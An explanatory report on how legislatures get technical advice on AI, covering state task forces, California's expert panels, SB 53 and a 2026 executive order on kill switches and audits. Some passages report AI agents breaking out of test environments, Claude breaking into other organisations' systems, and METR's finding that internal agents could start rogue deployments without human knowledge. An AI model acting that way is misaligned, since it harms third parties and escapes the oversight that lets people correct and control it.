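# Expert working groups that advise legislatures on AI, and how frontier developers can give them information

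## Why legislatures seek technical advice on AI

Legislatures pass laws on subjects that few of their members have worked in, such as drug safety and aircraft design, and they have long asked outside specialists for help. An advisory body is any group or office that gives a legislature findings or recommendations but has no power to make rules. Many advisory bodies are working groups, which are temporary and have a set question and usually a deadline. Statutes often call these groups task forces.

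Legislators in a large majority of US states introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by an expert group that California's governor had requested. AI is an awkward subject for lawmakers because a handful of companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and the technology can change noticeably in the months a bill takes to pass.

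### Who writes statutes and who writes rules

A legislature is the elected body that makes statutes. California's has two houses, the Senate and the Assembly, and both must pass a bill before the governor can sign or veto it. Members cannot study every bill, so each house divides the work among committees, small groups of members who specialise by subject. A committee hears witnesses, reads a staff analysis, and can amend the bill before voting on whether to advance it.

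Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, was introduced in the Senate on January 7, 2025, passed there on May 28, passed the Assembly on September 12 and became law on September 29, according to Plural Policy's bill-tracking page, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill the day before the Assembly's vote. Its staff analysis for that hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), begins with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed before convening a group of experts on frontier models.

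Committees also draft legislation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worked on an earlier version of SB 53 that required outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The audit requirement entered the bill in July 2025 but was not in the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

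An executive agency carries out what statutes require, such as collecting reports, issuing licences and running programmes. A regulator is an agency that can also set binding requirements for firms in a particular field and act against those that break them, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. These requirements are called rules or regulations. A rule binds much as a statute does, but an agency can make one only within the powers the legislature has given it. An agency can amend its own rules, whereas changing a number in a statute requires the legislature to pass another statute.

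SB 53, which appears in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves very little to agency regulation. The Legislature set the definitions and duties in the law itself. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives reports of serious incidents and may adopt regulations only on which federal requirements can stand in for California's own incident reporting. The Department of Technology has a purely advisory role. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, it must recommend whether the Legislature should update the law's main definitions, taking into account input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government.

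### Frontier models, frontier developers and deployment

The models at issue are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and which can be used for many different tasks. Bommasani and colleagues call the most capable of these "frontier models." Companies need a more precise definition to know whether a law applies to them, so the Legislature used numerical criteria.

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. A start-up that has spent heavily on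 training but sold little is therefore spared those duties. CSIS notes that the European Union uses a lower computing threshold and can also designate smaller models directly.

Computing power is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a stand-in for capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now argues that it is a poor one. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, McCandlish explained that much of the recent gain had come from better algorithms and not just from more computing. He also said that reliance on the 10²⁶ test had already left an incident involving Hugging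 Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵, a tenth of the present figure, which it expects would cover more of its own models.

A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, so Anthropic may well remain one. But the duty to report incidents applies to frontier models, and a capable model below the threshold is not legally a frontier model.

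The Legislature had based its central definition on a quantity that nobody outside the AI companies could check. The companies usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, and according to McCandlish, outsiders had been overestimating Anthropic's. Bommasani and colleagues had warned in 2025 that thresholds are necessary but imperfect, and that policymakers should be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. SB 53 does tell the Department of Technology to look for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

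A deployment area is a setting or kind of use in which AI operates, such as hiring, medical prescribing or a developer's own research. It is separate from how much computing went into a model, since the same model can be used in all of these areas, with quite different things at stake. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. SB 53 defines "deploy" more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, and its provisions on what happens inside the company use the term "internal use".

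Developers' internal use of AI is easy to overlook because customers never see it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied it with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, focusing on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. Reaching this conclusion required access that a legislative committee does not have, both to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI.

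### What outsiders can see, and what only the developer can

A legislator's staff could learn a fair amount from public documents about Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other work on a computer. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) did roughly this for 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They read documentation, websites, papers and governance documents, ran no experiments of their own, and tried to fill in 45 items for each agent. Claude Code was the only agent for which they found something on all eight safety items, which cover topics such as guardrails, outside testing and sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment). It is also one of four agents in the index with its own system card, a developer's published account of a system's tests and risks.

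Most of the others fared much worse. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety items were blank, and for 25 agents the developer had disclosed no internal safety results. A blank means only that the researchers found nothing public; the developer may have run the test without publishing the result. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

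Outsiders can learn more about Claude than about most AI models, but Anthropic's own records still contain a great deal that no public document could have revealed. In the summer of 2026, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, for cybersecurity tests in which Claude had reached the real internet by mistake. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, and disclosed them on July 30. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January incident in its own records, and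 an advisory body working from published material would not have known there was anything to look for.

Unpublished tests present much the same problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's public risk report of February 2026 rests substantially on evidence that is not public, including in-house test suites for AI research and in-house monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. Outsiders who see such material may be unable to share it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a high level of access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but the published assessment lacks much of what a legislator would need to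 understand why METR reached them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. It gives figures on the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model handles text after the first stage of training. Kaplan was responding to a similar release from OpenAI, and said that labs rarely share such data. These disclosures are useful, but they are voluntary, and the company decides what to measure and when to publish.

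Developers also have an incomplete view of how their systems are used. Staufer and colleagues observe that when a business builds an agent on another company's platform, the platform provider cannot anticipate every setting in which the agent will work, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. An advisory body that studies the use of AI in hiring would therefore probably have to question employers as well as frontier developers.

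### The evidence dilemma

A legislature cannot simply wait for the facts about AI to come out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". A government that responds too early may entrench a policy that does not work, and one that delays may leave people exposed to serious harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al. 2026) had already used the phrase in February, stressing that evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess while capabilities grow quickly.

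The 10²⁶ threshold shows the danger of acting early. California wrote it into statute in September 2025, so only another act can change it, and within fifteen months a leading developer was arguing that it missed some of the most capable models. The federal government's handling of Mythos shows the danger of acting late, because officials were still working out what to require after the capability existed. Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026 after it had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House considered a government review of the most capable models before release only after that, for the first time under the Trump administration, and the order it issued in June set up a voluntary scheme.

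One way to ease the dilemma is to start with a law that generates information. Ziosi interprets SB 53 this way: developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies gain some power to check. Brookings likewise describes the law as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

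The argument is good but limited, because a disclosure law produces evidence only on the subjects it covers. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind the law lists. Legislators will not learn from developers' filings on that subject, for example, whether a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants.

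The dilemma also assumes that waiting brings evidence. It often does when independent researchers can study a product freely, but when the evidence is in company logs, legislators may learn little from waiting another year unless someone asks for it or a law compels its disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues add that a legislature need not wait for observed harms, since modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries also count as evidence. The usual argument for an advisory body is that someone has to gather this material, assess it and put it in a form that a committee can use. The strength of that argument depends on who advises, what developers supply to them, and whether the advice works once the legislature has it.

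## How an advisory body is set up: mandate, appointment, term and powers

A legislature that wants advice on AI can form a committee of its own members, create a task force by statute, rely on a group that the governor convenes, order an agency to report, or ask a permanent office on its own staff. The table shows how each usually works in US states.

| Form | Who appoints | Who staffs and pays | How long it lasts | Can it demand information? |
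|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study committee of legislators | Legislative leaders | The legislature | Usually the months between sessions | Possibly, through the legislature's subpoena power |
| Statutory task force | Officials named in the statute | An agency or legislative office named in the statute | Usually one to two years | Only if the statute grants the power |
| Governor's group | The governor | The governor's office, agencies or outside institutions | Until it reports or the governor ends it | From state agencies, but not from companies |
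| Agency with a duty to report | Nobody; existing officials do the work | The agency | Until the legislature repeals the duty | Only within the agency's existing powers |
| Permanent technical office | Legislative leaders choose its head | The legislature | Indefinitely | Depends on the law behind it |

Advisory bodies often mix these forms. Wisconsin's study committee had more members of the public than legislators, and Washington's statutory task force had four legislators as voting members.

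By 2024, several governors had created AI task forces through executive orders, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. California's frontier expert group also began with a governor's request. A governor's order can direct state agencies. In January 2024, Governor Jay Inslee told Washington's technology agency to write guidelines for buying and using generative AI. But such an order cannot by itself make a private company hand over documents.

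MultiState's *States Studying AI*, an online tracker, separates states that created a dedicated group from those that gave the subject to an existing committee or agency. California's Department of Technology, which reviews SB 53's definitions each year, belongs in the second category. It has permanent staff, and its duty continues after it delivers a report.

Congress once had a permanent technical office, the Office of Technology Assessment. The states' permanent offices tend to be more general. Wisconsin's Legislative Council is a nonpartisan service agency that runs study committees on many subjects. It assigned three attorneys and an administrator to the one on AI. Kentucky's legislature has a standing oversight and investigations committee, which produced the Legislative Research Commission's *Executive Branch Use Of Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

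### What sixteen bills had in common

In early 2026, Kansas legislators considered a bill to create a statutory AI task force. The Kansas Health Institute, a nonpartisan research organisation, gave neutral testimony and compared the bill with what other states had tried. *Legislative Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Advisory Bodies* (Rowell, 2026) describes the institute's analysis of 16 bills and resolutions from 13 states and territories. The institute used the National Conference of State Legislatures website to find measures from the 2025 session that would establish an AI task force, council, commission or work group.

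Most of the bills specify the kinds of members and who appoints them. They usually combine legislators, agency officials and technical experts, but the proportions vary widely. In the Kansas Health Institute's bill-by-bill table (2026), Alaska's task force would have only seven legislators, while Hawaii's council would have 13 officials, four legislators and seven people invited by the governor.

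The bills generally give these bodies a broad subject, including the economy, the workforce, risks and possible regulation, but several focus on the government's own use of AI. New Jersey's proposed advisory council, for example, would study how state agencies buy, develop and use it. Such a group would need a frontier developer's internal records much less than one studying catastrophic risk would.

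Most of the bodies would last 12 to 24 months. Maryland's lasts the longest, at about four years. Guam's has the busiest schedule, with a progress report or draft framework due roughly every four months and a final report due within 20 months of the first meeting.

None of the 16 could make or enforce rules. The institute's table has no separate column for information powers, but no entry in its column on authority and limitations mentions a right to obtain documents or testimony from a company. The table is a summary and may omit such powers, so it is weaker evidence than the bills' full text. The closest provision to a compulsory submission is in a failed Texas bill, which would have required state agencies to send an advisory council inventories of their automated decision systems.

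According to the table, four of the bills had become law by February 2026 (in Guam, Maryland, Mississippi and West Virginia), six had failed and six were pending. These figures understate how many bodies were created. Virginia's bill counts as a failure because legislators folded it into another bill, which the governor signed in 2024. Kentucky's resolution also failed, but the legislature's leaders created an AI task force that year. Although the sample is described as "2025 session", two of the New Jersey bills date from 2024, and both would create the same council.

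The Kansas bill never left committee. Kansas already had a less formal AI task force, a non-voting group of legislators, officials, academics and company representatives meant to build legislators' knowledge. At the hearings, committee members asked whether wider bipartisan and geographic participation would make that group more credible.

### Washington State, from statute to result

Washington's task force is the most complete example of an advisory body created by statute, because it has finished its work and its recommendations have been through a legislative session. The Attorney General requested the bill, which took effect on March 18, 2024. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024) gave legislative leaders four appointments, one from each of the two largest party groups in each house, and gave the Attorney General the other 15. The Attorney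 General's appointees had to have experience in technology policy. They represented state offices, a university, several industries, organised labour, public safety, the LGBTQ+ community and groups that advocate for people vulnerable to algorithmic bias.

These 19 people formed the executive committee, which voted on recommendations. They could set up subcommittees to do the detailed work and could appoint outsiders to those subcommittees jointly with the Attorney General. Every subcommittee needed at least one person with relevant industry expertise and one from an advocacy organisation.

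The final membership list from the Washington State Office of the Attorney General includes policy or responsible-AI staff from Microsoft and Salesforce, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Salesforce's representative held the LGBTQ+ seat. The list shows nobody under "business associations", a seat the statute requires. It puts Microsoft's senior director of public policy under "software industry", which the statute does not mention.

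At the first meeting, in July 2024, members went over bylaws and set up subcommittees. The Washington Examiner's *Attorney General’s AI Task Force holds its first meeting* reports that Changlin Li of the AI Safety Awareness Group objected during public comment that two years was too long to wait for recommendations, because AI requires people to "think in months and weeks". The statute partly addressed this concern by requiring a preliminary and an interim report before the final one. However, the preliminary report made only one recommendation, on child sexual abuse material. The task force had spent its early meetings mostly on its own organisation (Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force, 2024).

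The Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) added eight recommendations, and its final report of July 2026 added two. By then its eight subcommittees had met more than 75 times, and the task force had sent drafts to more than 300 stakeholders for comment before voting in public, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General (2026). The office counts eleven recommendations in all. Legislators introduced bills on eight of them and enacted four in whole or in part. *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (Brewer, 2026), a lobbyist's summary for an insurance agents' association, matches the recommendations to bills.

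| Recommendation | Reported | Bill | Result by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI-generated child sexual abuse material easier to prosecute | Dec 2024 | SB 5105 | Enacted |
| Keep clinicians in charge of health insurers' decisions to deny care | Dec 2025 | SB 5395 | Enacted |
| Disclose police use of AI | Dec 2025 | SB 6002 | Enacted in part, for licence-plate readers only |
| Regulate companion chatbots | July 2026 | HB 2225 | Enacted |
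| Require governance frameworks for high-risk AI | Dec 2025 | HB 2157, SB 6284 | Stalled |
| Make developers publish information on training data | Dec 2025 | HB 1168 | Stalled |
| Fund grants for AI innovation | Dec 2025 | HB 1833 | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
| Develop guidelines for AI at work | Dec 2025 | Amendment to HB 1833 | Rejected |
| Adopt federal principles for trustworthy AI | Dec 2025 | None | No action |
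| Invest in schools and higher education | Dec 2025 | None | No action |
| Create a permanent advisory body | July 2026 | None | No action |

Four out of eleven, though a respectable rate, probably overstates the task force's influence. Legislators introduced the health insurance bill in the 2025 session, months before the task force published its recommendation. The chatbot law also preceded the task force's vote for chatbot rules, which took place on April 24, 2026, after that year's regular session had ended. The clearest case of influence is the law on child sexual abuse material, because the bill followed the task force's December 2024 recommendation.

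The dates are not conclusive, because the subcommittees had been discussing some of these subjects since August 2024 and legislators on the task force could put ideas directly into bills. Representative Clyde Shavers, who sponsored the training-data bill, and Senator Marko Liias, who sponsored the Senate bill on high-risk AI, were both members. Neither bill passed. The recommendations on these two subjects were the ones that would have required AI developers in general to publish information about their training data and how they manage risk.

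### Mississippi, Wisconsin and Kentucky

Mississippi also set up its task force by statute, but only government members can vote. The Mississippi Legislature's *Senate Bill 2426* (2025) created voting seats for two legislators and five state officials, including the Attorney General and the head of the state's National Guard, and let outside experts join only as non-voting members. At the first meeting, a co-chair nominated representatives of Amazon Web Services and the chipmaker NVIDIA, whom the companies would choose. PEER, a legislative evaluation committee, provides staff support. The task force may also accept gifts from companies if it reports them.

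The Mississippi Artificial Intelligence Regulation Task Force's *Report One* (2026) is based on six meetings, two of which included tours, one at a university and one at a community college. It recommends that the state adopt the federal definition of AI and that public bodies tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Amazon's representative contributed material to the report, mostly on where the state could use more AI, such as help with government forms and planning, and on the extra staff the state's technology agency would need. These suggestions are useful, but they come from a company that sells cloud and AI services, and they are very different from the test results or incident records that only a developer holds.

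In Wisconsin, legislative leaders defined the study committee's question and chose its chair in April 2024, then added three more legislators and eight members of the public in June. The committee met five times and finished in December. The Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Study Committee on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Wisconsin* (2025) lists a Google employee as a public member with a full vote. Google and Microsoft also sent witnesses. The official summary of their testimony covers the benefits of AI, company initiatives and comparisons of AI with electricity and the printing press, but includes nothing from internal testing.

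The committee's chair had hoped that two state agencies, the Public Service Commission and the Department of Administration, would testify, but both declined, and the chair suggested that members contact them directly. The report mentions no attempt to compel either agency. The committee made seven recommendations, none of them a draft bill. The most contested, which passed by seven votes to four, advised the Legislature to focus on protecting data instead of regulating AI. The Google employee on the committee voted for it, though it would have passed without that vote. All twelve members agreed that the Legislature should consider a permanent body to review new technologies.

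Kentucky kept its task force almost entirely inside the legislature. The Legislative Research Commission, which is made up of legislative leaders, created it on May 30, 2025 (Mays Bledsoe and Bray, *Report of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, 2025). All nine members recorded as present at the first meeting of the 2025 interim were legislators, and people from the state Chamber of Commerce and the technology agency attended as guests (Kentucky Artificial Intelligence Task Force, *Minutes of the 1st Meeting of the 2025 Interim*, 2025). A failed 2025 resolution would have added four university experts.

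A committee of this kind has a short route from advice to law. An earlier Kentucky task force made 11 recommendations in 2024, according to News From The States. Horsley (2025) reported for the Kentucky Lantern that several became law the next year in legislation sponsored by the task force's co-chair, Senator Amanda Mays Bledsoe. The Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Bledsoe Leads Kentucky AI* credits the task force with Senate Bill 4, which set the state's first guidelines for AI in its own agencies. That source is Mays Bledsoe's own party group, but the sequence of events supports its claim.

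The 2025 Kentucky Artificial Intelligence Task Force worded its *AI Task Force Recommendations* cautiously. In most of the ten items, it asks the legislature to "consider" or "acknowledge" something, on subjects ranging from the protection of minors online to the water and power that data centres need. One item is a proposal for a wider AI work group with industry, universities and citizens, for much the same purposes as the failed resolution. The recommendations do not include a request for information from the companies that train AI models.

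### Which clauses decide what developers hand over

The statute that created Washington's task force gives it a wide subject but very little means of investigating it. Section 2(4) requires the task force to examine the "development and use" of AI by private and public organisations, and to make findings on 17 topics, including high-risk uses, training data and security testing before release. But this mandate does not require developers to answer the task force's questions.

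Definitions can narrow a mandate in ways that are easy to miss. Section 2(8) defines "training data" as labelled data, such as annotated images. Developers train foundation models largely on unlabelled text, so on a literal reading, the task force's instruction to study training data leaves out most of what those models learn from.

Section 2(2), which sets the task force's membership, reserves a seat for technology industry groups, whose staff may know no more about a particular model's tests than a well-informed outsider. The provision on subcommittees is more promising because it lets the executive committee invite participants for a single occasion. A developer's safety researcher could have explained one set of results without joining the task force for two years, but only if the company agreed to send someone.

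Under section 2(3), the Attorney General's office staffs the task force and can hire consultants for research and data analysis. These consultants have no more right to a company's records than the task force does. The office also enforces the state's consumer protection law and could later sue a developer, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to give its staff unflattering test results. The statute does not require the office to keep such material separate from its enforcement work.

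The publication rules add to that problem. Meeting summaries and any subcommittee reports must go online within 30 days. This is good for public trust, but the statute makes no exception for confidential submissions. It doesn't compel companies to provide anything or protect what they volunteer, which leaves protection to the state's general public-records law. The task force eventually recommended that the Legislature require developers to publish information about their training data.

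Mississippi's statute allows its AI task force to work in private but does not require companies to give it information. Clause 12 describes the task force's work as touching on "sensitive matters of security" and exempts its meetings, work and findings from the state's open meetings and public records laws. Companies could therefore speak more freely, but the public has no right to see what they supplied. In practice, the task force held three public hearings and published summaries of all six meetings. A later state bill, for an AI task force that would begin meeting in September 2026, would require every meeting to be open.

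Washington's legislators knew that developers held relevant test results. Their statute's findings mention an October 2023 federal executive order that directed developers of certain highly capable models to share safety test results with the US government. The Trump administration has since rescinded that order, and the statute gave the task force no power to require developers to share the results with it.

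## Expert panels and negotiating groups in California and Colorado

Washington's task force included both scholars and representatives of interest groups, while California and Colorado mostly kept the two separate. California used expert panels, whose members are chosen for their knowledge and speak for themselves. Colorado used negotiating groups, whose members represent affected interests, such as employers, technology companies and consumers, and try to agree on a text.

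An expert panel tries to find out what is true, for instance whether frontier models make it easier for a novice to build a biological weapon. A negotiating group tries to find out what the parties will accept, for instance on who should be liable when a hiring tool discriminates. If scientists examine the same evidence separately and reach the same answer, that is some reason to believe it. If a chamber of commerce and a consumer group vote for the same text, that shows each prefers it to what would happen otherwise, but the text may still work badly. An expert panel can be right about the evidence and still recommend something that no majority will vote for.

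Governors, not legislatures, convened both of California's panels and the Colorado group that reached agreement. Advice from a group the governor picked also hints at which bill the governor would sign.

### California's first panel

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. From January 1, 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. They would have had to keep the full audit report for as long as the model was available, plus five years, and give the state's Attorney General access on request.

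Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it would curtail innovation, CalMatters reported. On September 29, he asked three people to advise the state on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. He wanted an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the models and their risks, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener. That question suited an expert panel, whose members did not have to represent the companies or their critics.

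In December, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads* (2024) scheduled a draft report for the first quarter of 2025 and a final report by summer, for both the governor and the Legislature. The panel met both dates. Scholars from the three co-leads' institutions helped write the draft, and 24 outside reviewers read it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Janet Napolitano, a former US homeland security secretary. None of the reviewers listed a frontier developer as an affiliation.

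The Governor of California (2025) announced the draft on March 18, 2025, with an invitation to comment. The public had until April 8, three weeks. According to CalMatters, the panel suggested that lawmakers:

- encourage developers to disclose risks to those who build on their models;
- have outsiders evaluate advanced models;
- consider protecting whistleblowers;
- look at whether the state needed a system for learning about dangerous capabilities.

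The draft's cautious suggestions drew mixed reactions. A representative of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, praised the panel for helping to avoid duplicate regulation by reviewing existing law. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that the draft mainly urged California to wait and see. He feared it would slow bills on harms already documented, at a time when about 30 AI bills were before the Legislature. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported SB 1047, called the draft progress but wanted more specific proposals. Wiener said his office was considering which recommendations could go into a smaller bill, SB 53.

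### What changed between March and June

More than 60 people and organisations sent comments on the draft. Bommasani and colleagues report in the final version that academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The final version summarises the comments without naming who made them, so a developer could criticise the draft without being publicly identified, although some respondents published their own comments.

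Several commenters criticized the draft for drawing lessons from the tobacco and oil industries, where companies withheld or misrepresented evidence of harm. They argued that AI companies had been more cooperative, since they already publish system cards, safety reports and the weights of some models (the learned numbers that let anyone run them). The panel kept the examples, but the final report includes a disclaimer that it does not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. It adds that time will tell whether the companies' public promises bring real accountability.

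The panel made larger changes on other points. Some commenters called it necessary to use computing power to decide which companies a law covers, while others wanted the panel to reject the idea more firmly. The panel strengthened its criticism, concluding that a computing power threshold may work best as an easy first filter for companies that deserve a closer look. It also gave more weight to starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, because a broad one would make the important reports hard to find. It added material on whistleblowers who are not employees, developers' internal use of AI, and the possibility that companies would challenge compulsory disclosure under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

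The panel did not give Stein the detailed legislative advice he had asked for. In its final report, dated June 17, 2025, the panel still declined to argue for or against any bill. It also left out subjects that many commenters had raised, such as the use of AI in particular industries, because it understood the governor's request to be about frontier models.

The panel's most consequential change may have been adding that, since March, evidence had grown that models contribute to the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of humans losing control of AI. It relied largely on what the companies had published. In April, OpenAI stated that its models were on the verge of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic disclosed that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

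These were good sources, and companies have little reason to exaggerate the dangers of a product they are about to sell, although talk of danger might also advertise a model's power. But the panel had no right to see the tests behind the statements. If OpenAI and Anthropic had published less that spring, the panel's case that the risk had grown would have been weaker, whatever the companies' tests showed.

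### Which recommendations entered SB 53

On July 9, three weeks after the final report, Wiener announced a much larger version of SB 53 and quoted the sentence about growing evidence in his press release. The bill already protected whistleblowers and proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The amendments added requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The table compares the panel's advice with the law that Newsom signed in September.

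| Advice in the June 2025 report | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Make developers publish information about safety practices and testing | Adopted for large frontier developers |
| Require incident reports from developers and accept voluntary ones from users | Adopted; members of the public can also report |
| Protect whistleblowers | Adopted for employees; the bill had protections before the report |
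| Have independent outsiders assess models | Legislators added an audit requirement in July, then removed it |
| Avoid relying on computing power alone, or on generic measures of company size | Mostly not followed; computing power alone defines a frontier developer, and revenue determines who has the heavier duties |
| Make thresholds easy to revise or replace | Adopted weakly; an agency recommends changes each year, but the Legislature must enact them |

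The bill as amended in July would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, but the California Legislature chose the Office of Emergency Services in the final text.

The bill therefore adopted much of the panel's advice on disclosure but little of its advice on outside checking. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as an attempt to implement the panel's recommendations, and said it was narrower than SB 1047 and took a "light-touch approach".

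It is harder to know how much of this would have happened without the panel. SB 1047 had already dealt with safety plans, and Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily committed to test their models and set up safety protocols. Wiener presented the amendments as a way to turn those commitments into law. The panel probably contributed a respectable reason to support a narrower bill, from people the governor himself had consulted.

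Ziosi credits the panel with first setting out the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53, and says the law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Several of Ziosi's co-authors worked on the 2025 report, including Singer and Cuéllar (who has since joined Anthropic), so this is partly the panel's own account of its influence. Wiener and the Assembly committee support the claim about the panel's role in SB 53, and neither had much reason to flatter the governor's experts.

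### Executive Order N-9-26 and the second panel

A year after signing SB 53, Newsom wanted to go beyond its disclosure requirements. By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that the technology could kill everyone, and several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) noted that the governor was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch" for shutting models down in an emergency.

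The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on September 18, 2026, told the state's Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The agency had to report on whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

1. Large frontier developers would have independent verification organizations, private bodies that the state will certify under a new law, working on site to carry out periodic audits and evaluations.
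2. Such organizations would set the standards for independently verifying companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
3. Frontier models would need a kill switch, and one of these organizations would keep checking that it worked.
4. Companies would have to report a range of incidents in which they lose control of a model, including the kind that had just occurred.

These questions are much narrower than the one Newsom asked in 2024. The first panel could decide what mattered about frontier models, while the second was asked to help the agency work out whether four existing proposals were practical. The narrower task suited the short deadline of November 16, 59 days after the order. But a group that receives its options in advance is less likely to tell the governor that they are wrong.

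Five days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers:

- Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who had worked on products at Google and Twitter;
- Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI;
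- Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former acting head of the White House science office;
- Rob Reich of Stanford University, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

Hadfield had also reviewed the first panel's draft. The governor's office described a group whose work combined technology, policy and governance, and said it would consult technical researchers on AI safety. Their advice was needed because whether a developer can reliably shut down a model running in many places is an engineering question, and the order gave nobody a right to see the companies' own evidence on it.

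The state released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 18. Johnson (2026) reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the experts had drawn up the recommendations. But according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Government Operations Agency developed the report in consultation with them. The academics wrote and signed the 2025 report themselves. With an agency as author, legislators have a harder time telling which recommendations the experts would defend and which came from the administration.

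The report supports all four ideas in some form. It proposes wider incident reporting, verified plans for containing a model and shutting it down, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Johnson said this power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

Two proposals went beyond the four items that the order set as a minimum. One would have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which now write their own. The other would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs its successor without human input. To enforce such a cap, officials would need regular information about how much of its research a developer had handed over to AI.

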